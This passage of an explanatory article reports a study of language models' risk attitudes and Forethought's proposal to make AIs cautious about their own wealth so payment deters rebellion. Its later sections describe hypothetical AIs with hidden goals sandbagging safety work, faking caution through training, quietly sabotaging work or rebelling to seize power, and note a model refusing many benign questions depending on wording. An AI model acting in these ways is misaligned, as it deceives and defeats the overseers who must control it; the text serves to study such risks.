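The researchers also asked nine models from different developers to choose for themselves, for a human, and for another AI. In the last two cases, the models had to estimate what the human or other AI would prefer.

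| Model (developer) | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
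| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five models were clearly more cautious for a human than for themselves. The other four hardly changed, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which treated a human's tokens exactly as it treated its own. Most people are risk-averse, so a model that tried to match an unknown user's risk attitude should become more cautious. A model that followed Buchak's default should too.

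In another version, the tokens determined how many extra processors the model would get, how strongly its later answers would be steered toward helpfulness, or how much money a human would receive. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, eight of the nine, reacted to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were toward caution. No model received anything, and the researchers take no position on whether the models treated the stakes as real.

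Larger sums made the leading models more cautious. The gamble paid either 50% or 150% of its average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest. Sonnet 5 gave up 10% and 24%. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral at $10, gave up about 8% at $10 million. The prompt stated the average, so poor arithmetic can't explain this. Constant relative risk aversion, the attitude in Jones's models, can't either, because γ would have to rise from about 0.75 to about 1.9 to fit Sonnet's answers. Somebody who tests a model with a small account before giving it a large one will therefore underestimate its caution.

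### Why newer models follow the average

Older models were closer to neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together, or when the prompt told them to explain their reasoning. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and found that most of the older ones had calculated the average correctly but then based their choice on the story in the question instead. So better calculation probably doesn't fully explain why newer models are neutral, even though both conditions make the average easier to calculate.

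Two other language models classified the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against the option with the higher average, along with a sample of choices that followed it. Newer models more often ignored the story altogether. Among OpenAI's models, the share of answers that ignored it rose from 35% to 93%. This is only moderate evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its choice, but it fits the choices themselves. The stories shifted GPT-4o's answers in 10 of the situations tested, and its successor's answers in only one, a decision about a pension fund.

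Ignoring the details of a choice makes a model predictable, but those details may contain the reason to be careful. For example, a hundred doses of a medicine aren't worth twice as much as fifty if only sixty people are ill. A model that treats every quantity as utility will get such cases wrong, even if its calculations are correct.

### The two exceptions from Anthropic

Claude Opus 5 is more cautious than other leading models. The paper's figures also show that it is less stable, meaning that irrelevant changes to a question affect it more, although the paper describes it as substantially more stable. The figures measure how far a model's certainty equivalent moves when it should stay the same, so larger numbers mean less stability. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and no more than 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Presenting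 the sure amounts together instead of separately moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the two options moved it by 0.95.

Those shifts are about as large as the difference between Opus 5's choices for itself and its choices for a human. That difference is probably real, because the researchers kept the rest of the question fixed. But a claim about how cautious Opus 5 is means little unless it includes how the question was asked.

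Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 more realistic situations. In one, an AI can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that human review might catch errors it couldn't see. If that explanation is accurate, the choice isn't risk aversion, because someone who doesn't want more of something has no reason to prefer a gamble that gives more of it on average. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini treated independent decisions as a quantity to maximize, and took the gamble even when the guaranteed number was 34.

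The later Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a human. On the question about independent decisions, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues describe this as extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer isn't the same as choosing the safer option. As they also say, the effect of the order suggests that the model's safety filter was reacting to the wording.

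### What even odds can't reveal

Every gamble in the study has even odds, so we can't tell whether any of the models would choose in Allais's pattern. GPT-4.1 valued an even chance of 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens. Either concave utility (about x^0.71 for x tokens) or a cautious risk function (about r(p) = p^1.4) could explain this, as with the user who valued an even chance of $100 at $40.

The two explanations predict different choices in Allais's safe pair. Suppose the model can have 100 tokens for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 125, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing. With concave utility, it takes the gamble. With the risk function, the gamble is worth about 99.6 tokens to it, so it takes the certain 100. In the long-shot pair, both versions of the model prefer a 10% chance of 125 to an 11% chance of 100, so only the version with the risk function violates independence.

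A model that is neutral at even odds could also violate independence. Its risk function might equal p when p is 50% but give certainty a special weight, as Allais thought a prudent person might. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. They also want tests with very small chances of extreme outcomes, which matter most for safety. They don't know whether answers about hypothetical gambles predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

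### Paying an AI not to rebel

If an AI with bad goals were risk-neutral about its own resources, people would have to offer it a great deal to keep it from rebelling. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of a system that wants only to make paperclips. Suppose it thinks a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of giving it the whole universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Nobody would want to give up that much, and the AI probably wouldn't believe the offer.

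Forethought therefore suggests that developers train AI systems to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) about their own wealth. For an AI with wealth w in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, the utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where a higher α means more caution. Forethought's main example uses an α of 0.01. Such an AI finds an even chance of $100 or nothing about as good as $38 for certain. Utility can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already brings it to 0.99995, so controlling the universe would add almost nothing.

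Suppose this AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with a probability of 50% and leave it with nothing otherwise. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised x dollars and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which requires exp(−0.01x) to be below 1/51. The payment must then exceed 100 × log 51, or $393.18, which Forethought gives as about $394. If the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year, a wage of around 10 cents a day is enough.

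More generally, if q is the chance of payment and s is the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the payment must exceed (1/α)·log(q/(q − s)). With an α of 0.01, this gives:

| Chance of payment | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | $82 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 99% | 90% | $240 |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 |
| 99% | 99.9% | no amount is enough |

The AI's confidence that it will be paid matters much more than the size of the payment. Forethought still recommends offering tens or hundreds of times the minimum, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them. Developers may also have a moral reason to pay more, since future AI systems might have interests of their own.

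Payment could also persuade the AI to do work it would otherwise do badly on purpose. Suppose solving an AI safety problem would lower its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want nearly 2% of the universe in return, and the cautious one would want $1.99.

Developers wouldn't have to achieve an α of exactly 0.01. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would rise to about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a reasonable price for the work of a very capable system. Too high an α is also a problem, because an AI with an α above about 0.07 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than take a 51% chance of $394.

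The leading models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested are much less cautious than this. Opus 5 valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at roughly $8.5 million. With an α of 0.01, it would have valued that gamble at $5,000,069.

### Why CARA instead of Nora's rule

The proposed AI satisfies the independence axiom because all its caution comes from concave utility. Forethought rejected Quiggin's and Buchak's theories, partly because CARA puts an upper limit on utility.

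Nora's rule shows why the limit on utility matters. Suppose an AI has her risk function, r(p) = p², and values resources in proportion to their amount. A 50% chance of taking over gets a weight of 0.25, and a 51% chance of being paid gets a weight of only 0.26. People would therefore have to offer the AI 96% of the universe to dissuade it from trying to take over, compared with 98% for a risk-neutral AI. Even if it were certain of being paid, it would want a quarter of the universe. An AI could combine Nora's risk function with bounded utility, so this isn't an objection to weighting by rank itself.

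Forethought's other reasons are harder to avoid. Nora would pay to bind herself and might refuse free information, and an AI with her preferences could do the same. A CARA chooser has no such conflicts. As Wilkinson noted, repeating a gamble doesn't make a CARA chooser more willing to take it either, so an AI running as thousands of copies couldn't justify taking more risk by considering all the copies together.

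A trainer would also find CARA easier to reward correctly. Nora accepts small gambles when the rest of her wealth is uncertain enough, so a trainer who didn't know what else an AI like Nora expected to receive couldn't tell whether it had chosen as intended. Independent background risk never changes a CARA chooser's decision. Among agents who maximize expected utility, CARA is also the only kind of risk aversion that makes choices independent of wealth. Forethought makes this claim about risk aversion in general, but if Nora's utility is proportional to money, she too makes the same choices whether she has $1 or $1 million in the bank, as long as her wealth is certain.

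Forethought concedes that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise. But it argues that an intelligent AI would have no obvious reason to abandon this preference, since nobody could exploit it. This may be true of an AI that already has the preference, but it doesn't make training more likely to produce such an AI.

### Whose resources are at risk

A user might not want an assistant that gave up $10 million in expected value to avoid a risk. Forethought answers that the AI only needs to be cautious with its own wealth. Hedge fund traders are usually careful with their own money, but their employers design bonuses to encourage them to take risks with the fund's money.

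Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 manages a portfolio that will end up worth between nothing and $1 million. Its owner promises to pay it $461 if the portfolio ends at $1 million, $68 if it ends at $500,000 and nothing if it ends at zero. These payments have utilities of about 0.99, 0.495 and 0. If the owner sets all the payments in between so that the AI's utility is proportional to the value of the portfolio, the AI is risk-neutral about the owner's money.

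Forethought says the owner could produce any other attitude to risk in the same way, but this isn't quite true if the owner is like Nora. If an AI maximizes the expected utility of its pay, and its pay depends only on the final result, then it also maximizes the expected value of some function of that result. It therefore satisfies independence with respect to her money, and no schedule of such payments can make it choose in Allais's pattern. Nora would have to pay it for choosing the plan she prefers, whatever happens afterward.

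Caution about resources could also spread to things that matter more. CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one. With an α of 0.01, an outcome 2,000 units below zero has a utility of about −485 million, so a 1-in-100-million chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. An AI that cared only about human welfare and had this attitude toward it might refuse to carry out a policy that would almost certainly help everyone, because of a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought accepts that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Pettigrew's cautious donor reached a similar ranking with far less caution.

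Regular pay would reduce this danger somewhat. Under CARA, an extra 394 units make a catastrophe of any size 98% less bad, so the AI cares a lot about being able to spend its pay if things go wrong. If it is 90% sure that it could, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 10. To tolerate a factor of 1,000, it would have to be 99.9% sure. When the risk is already very small, a useful instruction might easily multiply it by more than that. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare. It thinks CARA fits better with an AI that aims to follow instructions within fixed rules, because causing a catastrophe would then be a serious act of disobedience.

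### Systems too powerful to bargain with

No payment works once an AI thinks it is more likely to succeed in a rebellion than to be paid. But Forethought expects less powerful systems to come first, and these would have reason to doubt that a rebellion would succeed, since any apparent opportunity might be a test. People could pay them to reveal their real goals and to help make later systems safe.

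But this may only postpone a rebellion until it is almost certain to succeed. An AI that was sure of a salary worth $800 wouldn't rebel unless it put its chance of success above 99.97%. A risk-neutral AI might try much earlier and fail, which would give a clear warning. People would probably take a failed takeover more seriously than an AI that admitted to bad goals in exchange for money. However, the early attempt might succeed, and useful safety work might be worth more than a warning.

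Companies might also react badly to an AI that took the money. If they retrained it until it stopped accepting such deals, it might keep the same goals and hide them better.

Rebellion can also carry little risk. An AI could slowly change what people want, or leave small flaws in the work it does for them, with little chance that anyone would notice. A cautious AI would prefer such methods to an open attempt to seize power. An offer of payment would deter it from using them only if it thought people were more likely to pay than the methods were to succeed.

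Outsiders could also make the AI offers, but Forethought points out that they couldn't win just by promising more. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer and at most a 50% chance of being paid by an outsider, it will turn down the outsider even if offered the whole universe. But if it thought the outsider had a 52% chance of paying, $327 would be enough to hire it. Developers have an advantage because they can build up a record of keeping their promises. However, they also have the most reason to test their systems with fake offers, and an AI that discovered this would have less reason to believe the real ones.

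A related problem is that when nobody can check the work, an AI that works for pay only needs to appear to do it well. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can judge the results. In its example, a promise of about $633 in five years would be enough if the AI thought there was a 51% chance that people would keep it. Paying later helps only if good work makes payment more likely than bad work does.

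### Training an AI to be cautious

A developer could write risk aversion into the document that describes an AI's intended character, or train the AI to give cautious answers to hypothetical questions. The developer could also find a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to caution and add it whenever the model runs. Forethought also proposes offering the AI real lotteries, rewarding the choices that fit the intended α, and letting it spend its winnings.

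In this method, larger prizes make it easier to tell a risk-averse AI from a risk-neutral one. An AI with an α of 0.01 values a 50% chance of $10 at $4.88, so it should still prefer the gamble to a certain $4. A risk-neutral AI would value the gamble at $5, only 12 cents more, so trainers would struggle to tell the two apart. A 50% chance of $1,000 makes the difference clear, because the risk-neutral AI would value it at $500 and the risk-averse AI at $69.

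Forethought's more ambitious method works during ordinary reinforcement learning. The trainers pay the AI real money alongside its reward, and choose the sums so that each unit of reward adds the same amount to its utility. Suppose α is 0.01, each unit of reward adds 0.1 to the AI's utility, and later payments aren't discounted. The AI then gets $10.54 for the first unit, $11.78 for the second and $69.31 for the ninth. Anything that raises the AI's average reward therefore also raises the expected utility of its pay, so it can become more capable and more cautious at the same time.

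This exact match is also a weakness, because an AI that cares only about reward and ignores the money would behave the same way throughout training. Good results therefore wouldn't show that the AI had learned to be cautious about money. An AI also learns nothing about risk from this method when it can only succeed or fail, since every attitude to risk then favors the highest chance of success.

An AI with hidden goals might pretend to be cautious until training ended. Forethought thinks this is less likely than pretending to be obedient, because caution is simple and an AI might learn it before it could plan such a deception. The AI's exact goals also matter less, as long as they make it cautious about resources. As some evidence that models learn caution quickly, Forethought cites an experiment by Betley and co-authors in which training on just 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously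 between gambles and describe itself as cautious.

Training AIs to be cautious about their own resources might have side effects. Models that learned to write insecure code have also given malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Forethought worries that a model might similarly associate risk aversion with a timid or unambitious character, or one that regrets every lost bet. An AI that became cautious about everything might refuse useful work or, if it had hidden goals, never risk accepting a deal.

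The hardest question is whether caution learned from small prizes would extend to an opportunity to take over the world. Forethought suggests training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000. With an α of 0.01, almost all the rise in utility comes before $1,000, so training could cover nearly all of it. The AI would still have to learn that utility stays flat for every larger sum. In early experiments, Zhang and co-authors found that language models trained on low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, cautious when the hypothetical stakes were astronomically high, but nobody can safely run the same test with a real opportunity to seize power.
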